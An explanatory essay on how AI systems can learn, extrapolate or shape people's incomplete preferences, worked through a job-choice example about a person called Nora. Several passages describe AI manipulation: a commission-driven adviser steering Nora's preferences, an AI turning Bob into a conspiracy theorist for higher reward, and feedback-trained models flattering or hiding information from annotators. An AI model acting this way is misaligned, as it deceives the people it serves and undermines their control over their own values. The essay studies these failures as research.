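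This is a clear improvement in spotting missing information, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues listed asking a question among the possible responses, and their preference problems left out only one comparison between neighbouring options. A model may find it harder to notice a gap when nobody has suggested there might be one. The instructions also had a large effect. On a related set of paired problems, GPT-6 Astra got both problems in a pair right 76.7% of the time with the original instructions, and 98.3% of the time when the researchers spelled out what the response should contain.

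In these tests, a missing preference is one that the user has but hasn't mentioned, so asking the right person will reveal it. Nora may not have one. If the adviser asks her whether pay or meaning matters more, she might say "meaning" because it sounds better, and the adviser would record that as a fact about her.

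## Ways of asking that help people form preferences

If Nora forms a preference while answering the adviser's question, the adviser has some influence over what she ends up wanting. Several decision researchers conclude that whoever asks should try to help people form their preferences well. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) argue that a survey designer should work like an architect, who helps people build values they can defend, rather than an archaeologist, who carefully uncovers values that are already there.

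In contingent valuation, people state how much they would pay for something that has no market price, such as a cleaner lake. Under US law, the answers can help determine what a polluter owes. Gregory and his colleagues doubt that people have such figures in their heads. In a 1979 study by Slovic, Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, people judged how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society, as a multiple of a standard loss. The standard was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another, but the groups gave almost identical multiples. On average, the first group rated a death from alcohol at 0.91 times the standard, or $910,000, and the second rated it at 0.89 times, or $8,900. People had orderly views about which deaths were worse, but those views didn't correspond to any particular amounts of money.

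### A building code

Gregory and colleagues set out five requirements for a good valuation method. Each one corrects a fault in ordinary surveys:

| Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|
| People must put one price on something they value in many ways | Find out which aspects matter to them, value each one, then combine the values |
| Many people refuse to answer or say "zero" | Ask how valuable the thing is, not what they would pay |
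| Irrelevant matters affect the answer, such as dislike of the company at fault | List the sources of value and leave out those that shouldn't count |
| People have to understand complicated science | Let experts supply the facts and the public supply the values |
| The question doesn't fit the decision | Where a polluter must pay, ask what the loss is worth, whatever the respondent can afford |

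The second fault is common. In one survey about air quality, 35% of people refused to name a price or said zero, even though their other answers showed they valued the improvement highly. Some may have thought they shouldn't have to pay for clean air.

The proposed alternative comes from decision analysis, a set of techniques for breaking a hard choice into parts. After a spill in Lake Michigan, it might go like this:

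1. An analyst meets between three and ten groups with a stake in the lake, such as environmental campaigners and local businesses. Together they list everything about the damage that matters, and find a measure for each item, such as the number of dead fish per acre of beach.
2. Each group scores the possible levels of each measure and judges how much the different kinds of damage matter. The analyst checks that the answers fit together. If the worst beach damage is twice as bad as the worst fishing loss, which is four times as bad as the worst loss of genetic diversity, then the beach damage should be eight times as bad as the genetic loss.
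3. The analyst adds up the damage and converts it to dollars, using a part whose price is known. Suppose all three kinds of damage reach their worst levels and the fishing loss comes to $3 million. The beach damage is then worth $6 million and the genetic loss $750,000, for a total of $9.75 million.
4. The analyst varies the judgments to see which ones matter most. If the group had called the beach damage three times as bad as the fishing loss, the total would be $12.75 million.

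This design suits the 1979 finding because people only have to compare kinds of damage, and the dollar figure comes from a market. It would also work better than asking Nora whether pay or meaning matters more. The analyst has to set the range of each measure first, so Nora would compare a specific difference in salary with a specific difference in the work. This would make it harder for her to answer "meaning" just because it sounds better.

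But the analyst, like an architect, also influences the result. When groups arrive at different totals, Gregory and his colleagues suggest asking each one whether it would accept small changes that bring the totals closer. A group that agrees may have reconsidered, or may just be trying to cooperate. Gregory and his colleagues admit that every method affects the values people express, and that they can't know exactly how theirs would. They defend it on the grounds that the analyst records each step, so other people can inspect it. The method also involves fewer than 100 people, where an ordinary survey might have thousands, and as far as they knew, nobody had yet used it to value environmental damage.

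In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) call for a "building code", guidelines that protect against faults in how people construct preferences. According to Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), one fault they describe is that people may try to solve the wrong problem, using options or objectives they wouldn't consider the most important on reflection. Bond and his colleagues recommend a comprehensive list of objectives, because someone who forgets one may ignore information that would help her choose between her options.

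Payne and his colleagues add that the code should depend on whether the valuation is meant for prediction or design. Someone forecasting a referendum needs to capture whatever will sway voters on the day, including their anger at a particular company. An official designing a policy can reasonably ask for more considered answers.

There is little evidence yet on how well the code works. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a trial with two managers of oyster habitats, who practised on familiar decisions before turning to the real one. Their answers seemed free of the tendency to favour the most important attribute, which had affected people's choices about road safety, but two people are too few to show much. In *Decision-Pathway Surveys*, Gregory, Flynn and colleagues (1997) used a cheaper format to ask the public in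 Ontario about managing forest vegetation. Each person's path through a series of linked questions showed their main trade-offs and some of their reasoning.

### Talking a value through with a language model

A language model can talk with every user of an AI system, which a human analyst can't do. Carenini and Poole's *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking* (2002) already discussed what constructed preferences meant for AI research on finding out what people want. Blair, Larson and Law built a system that discusses a value with someone and turns the conversation into a personal reward model. They report the same two studies in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) and *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025).

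In the first study, 21 people watched a simple game in which four agents each own an orchard and one of them, coloured blue, moves around collecting apples. Participants had to say whether the blue agent was behaving respectfully. The conversation had four stages:

1. The system sorts a large pool of recorded games into clusters and shows the person a typical game from each. She says whether the agent was respectful and explains why in a few sentences.
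2. A language model guesses which features she is relying on, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggests others, such as whether it picks up garbage. She says whether the guess is right and whether the other features matter, and can go back and revise her judgments.
3. The system estimates how likely she is to call each of a new set of games respectful, and asks her about the one it is least sure of. It measures uncertainty as 1 minus the gap between the two probabilities. A game with probabilities of 55% and 45% scores 0.9, and one with 99% and 1% scores 0.02.
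4. A language model with the whole conversation in its prompt then serves as her reward model, labelling any new game as respectful or not.

The second study put nine people through a similar conversation about a driverless car that has to hit one group or another.

Afterwards, each person labelled 50 scenarios. Blair and colleagues used 30 of these to train ordinary neural networks and the other 20 to test every reward model. Their main comparison was with a language model that had the person's judgments and explanations but not the reflective part of the conversation.

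| Reward model | Respectful behaviour | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| One neural network per person | 59% | 79% |
| One neural network for everyone | 48% | 77% |

(The first column averages the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful games, so guessing would score about 50%. For the car, the table shows networks that received a list of each dilemma's features. Networks that received pictures scored 67% and 77%.)

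Reflection helped in both studies. In the first, the reflective system had four examples per person and did better than neural networks that had 30. People's ideas of respect varied widely. One person cared only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each. In the second, people agreed more about the car, and the networks trained on 30 examples did much better than the reflective system, which had six. The reflective system ran on GPT-3.5 according to one account and GPT-4 Turbo according to the other. Both are old models, so a current one might do better.

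It is less clear why reflection helped. The language model without reflection had less information, and in the 2024 account it also lacked answers about uncertain examples. The reflective system may simply have learned more about preferences people already had. This seems likely for the car, where only one of the nine participants went back to revise their judgments.

In the first study, seven of the 21 participants went back, and several told interviewers that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. Participants labelled the test scenarios after the conversation, so if the system suggested that garbage matters, a participant might adopt the idea and label the scenarios accordingly. The reward model would then score well for predicting a view that the system had given her. To measure how often this happens, experimenters could also have people label scenarios before the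 conversation, and randomly vary which features the system suggests. If people's definitions followed the random suggestions, the system would be supplying much of the content of those definitions.

### Training people to fit the algorithm

Blair and colleagues fitted a reward model to each person. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the reverse by influencing people to answer the way a learning algorithm assumes they do.

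The participants compared short paths taken by a delivery van on a grid. The van loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose it starts six moves away. On one path, it spends three moves collecting two coins and ends up seven moves from the destination. Its score is −1, and the best final score it can still reach is 42. On the other, it drives three moves straight towards the destination. Its score is −3, but it can still reach 44. Some algorithms assume that people prefer the path with the higher score so far, and others assume that they prefer the path with the higher possible final score. An algorithm that assumes the wrong rule will misinterpret people's answers.

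The experimenters tried to move people towards each rule in several ways:

| What they did | People per group | Shift towards score so far | Shift towards best final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed figures for the rule next to each path | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to work out the figure and use it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
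| Changed only the question | 9 | Yes, but small | Not statistically significant |

In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" and another group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" This difference in wording was enough to shift people's answers, but the effects of wording were hard to control. In a version of the game with random tunnels, one question was meant to make people consider how well each path turned out, but it significantly affected only how much they based their answers on the quality of the van's decisions.

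In most of the experiments, algorithms learned better reward functions from the influenced answers. The main exception was teaching people to use the score so far, which made the results worse in tests on the same game.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they aim to change how people express their preferences, not what they value. This fairly describes much of what happened in the game, because everyone had learned the points in advance. Teaching someone to work out the best final score was mostly teaching them to measure something already fixed.

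However, the trained groups also answered a different question from the control group, who said which path they preferred. People trained on the score so far said which path had the highest score so far, which someone can do perfectly without preferring either path. When the experimenters later asked people how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, the average answer was 4.2 on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). For the best final score, the average was 6.3. So the training could get people to apply a rule they only partly accepted.

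This kind of training can clarify people's preferences when they have already settled what counts and only need help applying it. Nora has no table of points to settle what counts for her. If the adviser trained her to compare jobs by lifetime earnings, her answers would become consistent and easy to learn from, but the training would have replaced her original answers and left the gap in her preferences.

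### Four tests for steering

If Nora comes to prefer the insurer after talking to the adviser, she could test whether the adviser helped her or steered her. She could check whether her preference lasts, whether it survives a change of wording, and whether she stands by it after learning how the adviser framed its questions and after hearing the best case for the hospice.

Even preferences that nobody has steered can partly fade. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008), 28 students rated features of jobs, such as a private office or a long commute. They then chose between a job with better pay and holidays and one with a better office and commute, and rated the features again. On a scale from −5 to 5, their ratings favoured the job they chose by an average of 0.41 before the choice, 0.95 just after it and 0.10 a week later. In a second experiment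 with 82 students, the increase after choosing disappeared within about 15 minutes in three of the four groups.

These jobs were imaginary, and the experimenters told the students afterwards that the offers were gone, so the students had little reason to keep thinking about them. Simon and colleagues also didn't ask anyone to choose again. Nora would still be wise to wait a week before resigning, though a preference that lasts a week may still be the result of manipulation. When experimenters secretly altered people's answers to a political survey, the false answers were still affecting their views a week later.

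Changing the wording would expose an adviser that relied on a well-chosen phrase. The test works best if the form of the answer also changes, from a choice to a salary or a rating, because that change revealed the conflicting answers about road safety. An adviser could still pass by drilling Nora in a single rule. If she learned to go by lifetime earnings, she would probably favour the insurer however anyone asked.

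The third test relies on Nora's judgment. In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (2001), Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues argue that people who judge moral or legal cases one at a time produce a pattern of outcomes that they would reject if they saw it whole. The adviser could therefore show Nora all her answers together and explain how it had framed each question. But she would judge them with her new values, like the reader whom a novel turned into an egoist. If the adviser had spent months telling her that only naive people turn down money, she might find out about this and thank it for curing her naivety.

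Hearing the best opposing reasons would reveal whether the adviser had left something out. Ideally, Nora would hear them from someone who believes them, such as a nurse who loves working at the hospice. A dishonest adviser could still pass this test by teaching Nora beforehand to dismiss such people as sentimental. An honest adviser could also fail it, because the nurse might change Nora's mind by being charming.

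### A preference that passes every test

A manipulative adviser could pass all four tests without telling Nora anything false. Suppose the insurer secretly pays a commission for each recruit, and the adviser can tell from Nora's messages that her parents' unpaid bills still trouble her. The adviser therefore starts with the practice question about the charity and the bank. As before, this leads Nora to give pay a weight of at least 0.55 and so prefer the insurer.

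A month later Nora gives the same answer, because she treats her first decision as a precedent. She favours the insurer whether she chooses, names a salary or gives a rating, since she uses the same weights each time. When the adviser truthfully explains that it began by asking about the charity and the bank, she still thinks that was a sensible question. The nurse then makes an excellent case for the hospice. Nora is moved, but she gives pay a weight of at least 0.55, so the hospice still comes second.

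If the adviser had begun with teaching and advertising, she would have preferred the hospice, and that preference could have passed the same tests. The adviser manipulated her by choosing the order to earn its commission and hiding this from her.

An honest adviser might have picked the same order by chance and left Nora with the same preference. Nobody can tell these two cases apart by testing the preference alone, so someone also has to examine the adviser. Telling Nora about the commission and the other order would make the third test much harder to pass, although she would still be judging from the position the first question put her in.

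It would be safer for the adviser to ask her both practice questions before either answer can guide the other, and then show her that her leanings conflict. She might resolve the conflict, or she might find that she still has no preference, which an adviser working for commission would rather she didn't notice. Auditors could also compare records of many conversations. If the adviser's opening question tends to change when the commission moves to a different employer, that is good evidence of steering, even if each conversation looks fair on its own.

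## Specifying an AI's goal when human values are incomplete

Taking away the adviser's commission would remove its motive for steering Nora, but its designers would still have to give it a goal. "Get Nora the job she wants" would not work, because she doesn't yet want either job more than the other. The designers could have the adviser work out what she would want after more thought, combine the preferences she already has, learn her reasons instead of her rankings, or leave the gaps in her preferences alone.

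### Extrapolating what people would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a man, Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is for B, which he would choose if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky's proposed AI would apply this idea to all of humanity. It would predict what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be and had developed further together, and it would act on the wishes they would then share.

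Yudkowsky treats the extrapolation as a starting point, meant to find out what sort of AI people would want on reflection, if they wanted one at all. The proposal's main merit is that the programmers don't have to get morality right themselves. The AI could discover that a practice everyone now considers normal is seriously wrong, as people eventually discovered about slavery.

He also expected extrapolation to run into trouble, and defined three measures of it:

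- **Spread** is high when the result is unpredictable, for example when small accidents would determine what the person ended up wanting.
- **Muddle** is high when a person's wishes contradict each other. Someone might not want a banana if he got one, but complain if he didn't.
- **Distance** is high when it would be hard to explain the result to the person as she is now.

Nora's problem is mostly one of spread. Two equally careful ways of reflecting led her to opposite jobs, so if an AI simulated her reflection many times, half the runs might end in one job and half in the other.

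Yudkowsky says that where the future depends on decisions people haven't yet made, the AI should leave the options open and wait. If there is too much spread and muddle, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down safely, rather than guess. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, suppose our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecake we have.

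Two days after writing this, he reconsidered how much agreement to require, because requiring agreement could make it too hard to replace the programmers' first design with a better one.

Extrapolation therefore works well for mistakes like Fred's, but it completes a person's values only where reflection would lead to one answer. Following the rule would leave Nora where she started. An AI that insisted on an answer would have to favour one way of reflecting over another, and the objections to idealization apply to any such choice. Extrapolating a long way makes this problem worse. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle a question about a mathematical game. It is hard to see why the scientist's interests should count as what the hunter-gatherer really wanted.

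### Combining the preferences people already have

Stuart Armstrong, who with Mindermann had proved that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, set out a different plan in 2019. He wanted to build a utility function from the preferences a person has at roughly one point in time:

1. Collect her partial preferences. Armstrong means judgments in her own mental picture of the world that compare situations differing in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Each has an intensity.
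2. Group similar ones and extend them to situations she has never considered.
3. Put them on a common scale and add them up, giving more weight to the intense ones.
4. Adjust the weights to reflect her meta-preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous.

A person has only a few of her preferences in mind at any moment, so in *One-step hypothetical preferences* Armstrong proposes estimating how she would react if a short question, an email or something on television raised an issue. This would have to be the first such prompt in perhaps a week, so that earlier ones couldn't sway her. The issue can be new to her, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of living Neanderthals should have human rights. Armstrong calls this the first tentative step of Yudkowsky's extrapolation, because it covers what she would think about a new problem but not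 what she would think if she were smarter. He expects some of her answers to contradict each other depending on wording and timing, but not to be random.

Suppose one wording leads Nora to care about pay with an intensity of 55 and meaning with an intensity of 45, and another wording reverses the figures. Her weight on pay is 0.55 under the first wording, which puts the insurer ahead by 5.2 to 4.8, and 0.45 under the second, which puts the hospice ahead by the same margin. The synthesis averages her answers, which gives a weight of 0.5 and a tie. A tie in a utility function means indifference, whereas Nora's preferences have a gap there. The function therefore ranks the improved hospice job above the insurer's, by 5.4 to 5.0, although Nora has no preference between those two either.

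Meta-preferences could break the tie. If Nora wishes she cared less about money, that wish might lower the intensity of her preference for pay from 50 to 40. With her preference for meaning still at 50, the weight on pay would fall to about 0.44 and the hospice would win. If she also wishes she did more for her parents, the two wishes might cancel out.

Armstrong accepts that his method constructs a utility function instead of discovering one, and that the result depends on a few arbitrary choices. He hopes these choices won't matter much, because any reasonable version would include strong general preferences, such as not wanting everyone to die, and so would avoid disasters. He also expects human preferences to become fixed before long, and would rather design a stable result than let them drift into one. This is a good defence if the aim is to avoid catastrophe, but it helps Nora less,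 since the arbitrary choices could decide which job she gets.

Some steps also remain unsolved. Armstrong agrees that machine learning can't yet extend a preference about conscious experience to every physical system that might have it. People also tend to reject values when someone else tells them what their values are. If the adviser tells Nora what she "really" prefers, she may well disagree. Armstrong suggests involving people in building the function, but he also raises the possibility that, if the function seemed safe enough, an AI might subtly manipulate them into accepting it. That would undermine much of what he does to stop the AI from influencing her answers.

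### Recording reasons instead of rankings

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) repeats the objection that rankings leave out people's reasons, and adds that a ranking doesn't distinguish a value from an addiction or a response to social pressure. Written principles contain more information than rankings, but they can be vague. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an AI instructed to "be helpful" could supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

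One proposed alternative is to use thick models of value, which set rules for what counts as a value and how values relate to one another, much as a grammar does for sentences. Such a model might exclude things people want only as a means to something else. It might also tie norms to what a community actually practises, test whether a value holds up from several points of view, or require a new value to improve on an old one.

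In moral graph elicitation, a method by Klingefjord and others, a language model interviewed people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asked what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. Some who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" ended up looking for ways the girl could consult trusted mentors. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another in a given situation would become wiser. These judgments form a graph, which the method uses to identify the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

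An interview like this could help Nora. The method excludes goals such as acquiring wealth because they are only means to other ends, so the interviewer would ask what she wants the salary for. If she answers that she wants to help her parents, she might find a broader value, such as being there for people who depend on her, that covers both the bills and the patients. She might also be able to use that value to decide when each should come first.

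But there may be no such value, or several that favour different jobs. A thick model can explain why Nora is torn without resolving the conflict. Like earlier experiments on reflective conversations, the interviews also leave unclear whether participants already held a value behind the slogan or formed one because the interviewer kept asking.

Edelman and colleagues call the approach "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that the approach describes good results without providing a way to train or control a system to achieve them. The approach doesn't tell people which values to hold, but its designers still have to decide what counts as a value or an improvement.

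### Leaving the gaps open

Finally, the adviser could keep every utility function that Nora finds acceptable, act only where they all agree, and otherwise ask her or choose something reversible. Suppose she now works in the original hospice job, and the adviser can accept or decline other offers for her. She still accepts any weight on pay from 0.4 to 0.6. Since the scores change steadily with the weight, the adviser needs to check only the two ends of the range:

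| Offer | Pay and meaning | Gain at 0.4 | Gain at 0.6 | What the adviser does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved hospice | 3.4 and 7.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | Accepts |
| Hospital manager | 6 and 5.5 | +0.3 | +1.2 | Accepts |
| Charity | 2 and 7.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 | Declines |
| Insurer | 7 and 3 | −0.8 | +0.8 | Asks |
| Advertising | 7.5 and 2 | −1.2 | +0.7 | Asks |

The adviser can settle three of the five offers without inventing a weight. Two of those three involve a trade-off, since the hospital job is less meaningful and the charity job pays less.

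How often the adviser has to ask Nora depends on how much she has left open. With her present range, it has to ask about any job that would require her to give up between about 0.67 and 1.5 points of meaning for each extra point of pay. If she accepted weights from 0.3 to 0.7, it would have to ask about anything between 0.43 and 2.33. An assistant that ran more of her life would face conflicts between many more values, and might interrupt her all day. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra already erred mostly by asking too often.

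The order of the adviser's questions can determine the preference Nora forms, so asking her isn't neutral either. Reversible options can also change her preferences. The adviser could arrange a month's trial at the insurer, but Nora might come back caring more about money.

If Nora doesn't answer, the adviser still has to do something by the deadline. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) propose a strict rule for a closely related problem, where the reward functions are those a person could come to have as she changes. The AI's behaviour must score at least as well as doing nothing on every one of these functions. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that no other policy beats on one function without doing worse on another. They call this ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". Its main drawback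 is that in many settings only doing nothing passes, which they suggest may be a reason to reconsider building the system at all.

The rule also depends heavily on what counts as doing nothing. We can treat each weight Nora accepts as one of the reward functions. If she already works at the hospice or the insurer, the adviser must leave her where she is. If she is unemployed and either job would be better than none, it may accept either. A cruder adviser that waited until every function agreed on the best offer would let both offers lapse, which is worse for her at every weight than taking either job.

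### The incentive to make people easier to please

An assistant that can change what people want may do so because of the goal it has. In the standard mathematical model of an AI's decisions, the reward function stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action *a* in state *s* now affects both the world and the person, through

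T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

the probability that they move to the new states s′ and θ′. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so an action can change the standard by which the person judges later actions.

Suppose the AI tries to satisfy the person as she is at each moment. It then maximizes the expected total of

R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

over all time steps *t*. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the result with Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob objects at first, which costs the AI 100 points. Once converted, he gives it 100 points each time it shows him another conspiracy. The AI has made up the loss by the second step, and from the third it comes out ahead.

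They also prove a more general result for simple cases in which the AI can permanently switch a person from one reward function to another. If the AI can earn a clearly higher long-run average score under the new reward function than it ever could under the old one, then over a long enough period every optimal policy makes the switch.

Nora's example shows why an adviser rewarded for satisfying someone has an incentive to influence their unsettled preferences. If she puts a weight of 0.5 on pay, either job gives her 5.0 points of satisfaction. The adviser could negotiate the improved hospice offer and score 5.4. It could instead score 6.6 with the unchanged insurance job by persuading her that money is nearly everything, which raises her weight on pay to 0.9. Persuading her that money hardly matters, with a weight of 0.1, would score the same 6.6 with the hospice job. She is hardest to satisfy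 when she is evenly torn, so the adviser gains by pushing her either way.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals and find a fault in each:

| Goal | Whose evaluation counts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Permits any influence she ends up approving of |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in her early views |
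| Natural shifts | The person as she would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping her develop better |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the AI leaves her development unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Can still reward quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One reward function chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
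| ParetoUD | Every self she could become | Often permits only inaction |

Yudkowsky's proposal has been classified under privileged reward. The usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles final reward, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore score well by flattering the annotators or hiding information from them.

An AI that relies on a person's initial views can still influence that person. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that served his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

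### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences, so designers should govern how they do it. Their system would try to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence.** It should limit conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement.** Her later self should not regret how things went.
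- **Bounded influence.** It should not shift her preferences too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity.** It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- **Empowerment.** When it is unsure what she wants, or she is in conflict, it should keep her options open.

These constraints would rule out a good deal of manipulation. The adviser couldn't lie to Nora about the hospice or turn her into a different person in a week. But several have weaknesses that matter most when preferences are incomplete.

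Reflective endorsement relies on the preferences Nora has at the end, which the adviser has helped to form. Carroll and colleagues found the same fault in final reward. If the adviser persuades her that money is nearly everything, she will probably be glad it did. Kanwal and Tran mention requiring endorsement over a longer window instead, which would help if her preferences from before the persuasion took hold also counted.

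Lasting conflict counts against inner coherence. Nora's conflict between pay and meaning may be a reasonable response to two good jobs, but the adviser could reduce the measured conflict by talking her out of caring about pay or about meaning.

Bounded influence seems the most promising, but the proposed formula compares only the average preferences under the system and under the baseline. Suppose Nora would have kept a weight of 0.5 without the adviser. If the adviser tossed a coin and pushed her to 0.9 or 0.1, the average would still be 0.5, and the formula would show no influence. Comparing the whole range of outcomes would fix this. Limiting the size of the influence still wouldn't protect her when the options are close, since moving her weight from 0.49 to 0.51 is enough to change her choice from the hospice to the insurer.

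Empowerment would protect her better, because it requires the adviser to keep both offers open while she is torn. But it is the only one of the five that Kanwal and Tran don't write as a formal constraint, and it would no longer apply once the adviser had ended her conflict.

So the proposal leaves less room for manipulation but doesn't solve the problem, and Kanwal and Tran don't claim that it does. They call the constraints one possible set and accept that designers must still decide which changes in a person count as improvements. They also point out that protecting a person's existing path can be wrong when that path involves addiction or discrimination.

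### Whether a model endorses its own values

Developers face a version of this problem with the models themselves, because a model would judge its training by values that the training shaped. Two large developers have published documents describing the values they intend their models to have.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models. Joe Carlsmith, one of the two lead authors, argued in 2021 that no single ideal self has authority over a person. Several Claude models are also listed as authors. Anthropic says it wrote the document mainly for Claude to read, uses it in training and treats it as the final authority on its vision for Claude, at least for its general-access models. It hopes future models will look back on the document as an "honest and sincere attempt" to explain their situation and why Anthropic shapes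 them as it does.

Anthropic wants Claude to be both broadly ethical and broadly safe, which includes not undermining people's ability to oversee AI. Where the two conflict, safety comes first. According to a passage quoted in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, this is mainly because Anthropic worries that its attempt to give Claude good values will fail. If it did, Claude's approval of its own values would be no safeguard, because Claude would be judging them by those same flawed values. In a passage quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic also predicts that parts of its thinking may later look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong", and says it will revise the constitution.

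OpenAI describes its equivalent, the Model Spec, as an evolving document that contains background values and explicit rules. OpenAI updates individual parts as it learns from public feedback and from how people use its models.

Anthropic has also asked models directly whether they endorse its document. A third-party summary, also called *Claude’s Constitution*, reports that it gave four models the full text and put the question to each of them 25 times:

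| Model | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | "Yes" in the opening sentence every time |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Consistent endorsement, after working through tensions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Explicit endorsement in 48% of responses |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Explicit endorsement in 16% of responses |

The summary notes a circularity problem. Anthropic trains its models on the document, so a model might endorse it because the values survive scrutiny or only because the training worked. Experimenters could learn more by borrowing a method from studies in which people defended altered survey answers as their own. They could give a model a version of the document with several values quietly reversed and see whether it endorses that version too.
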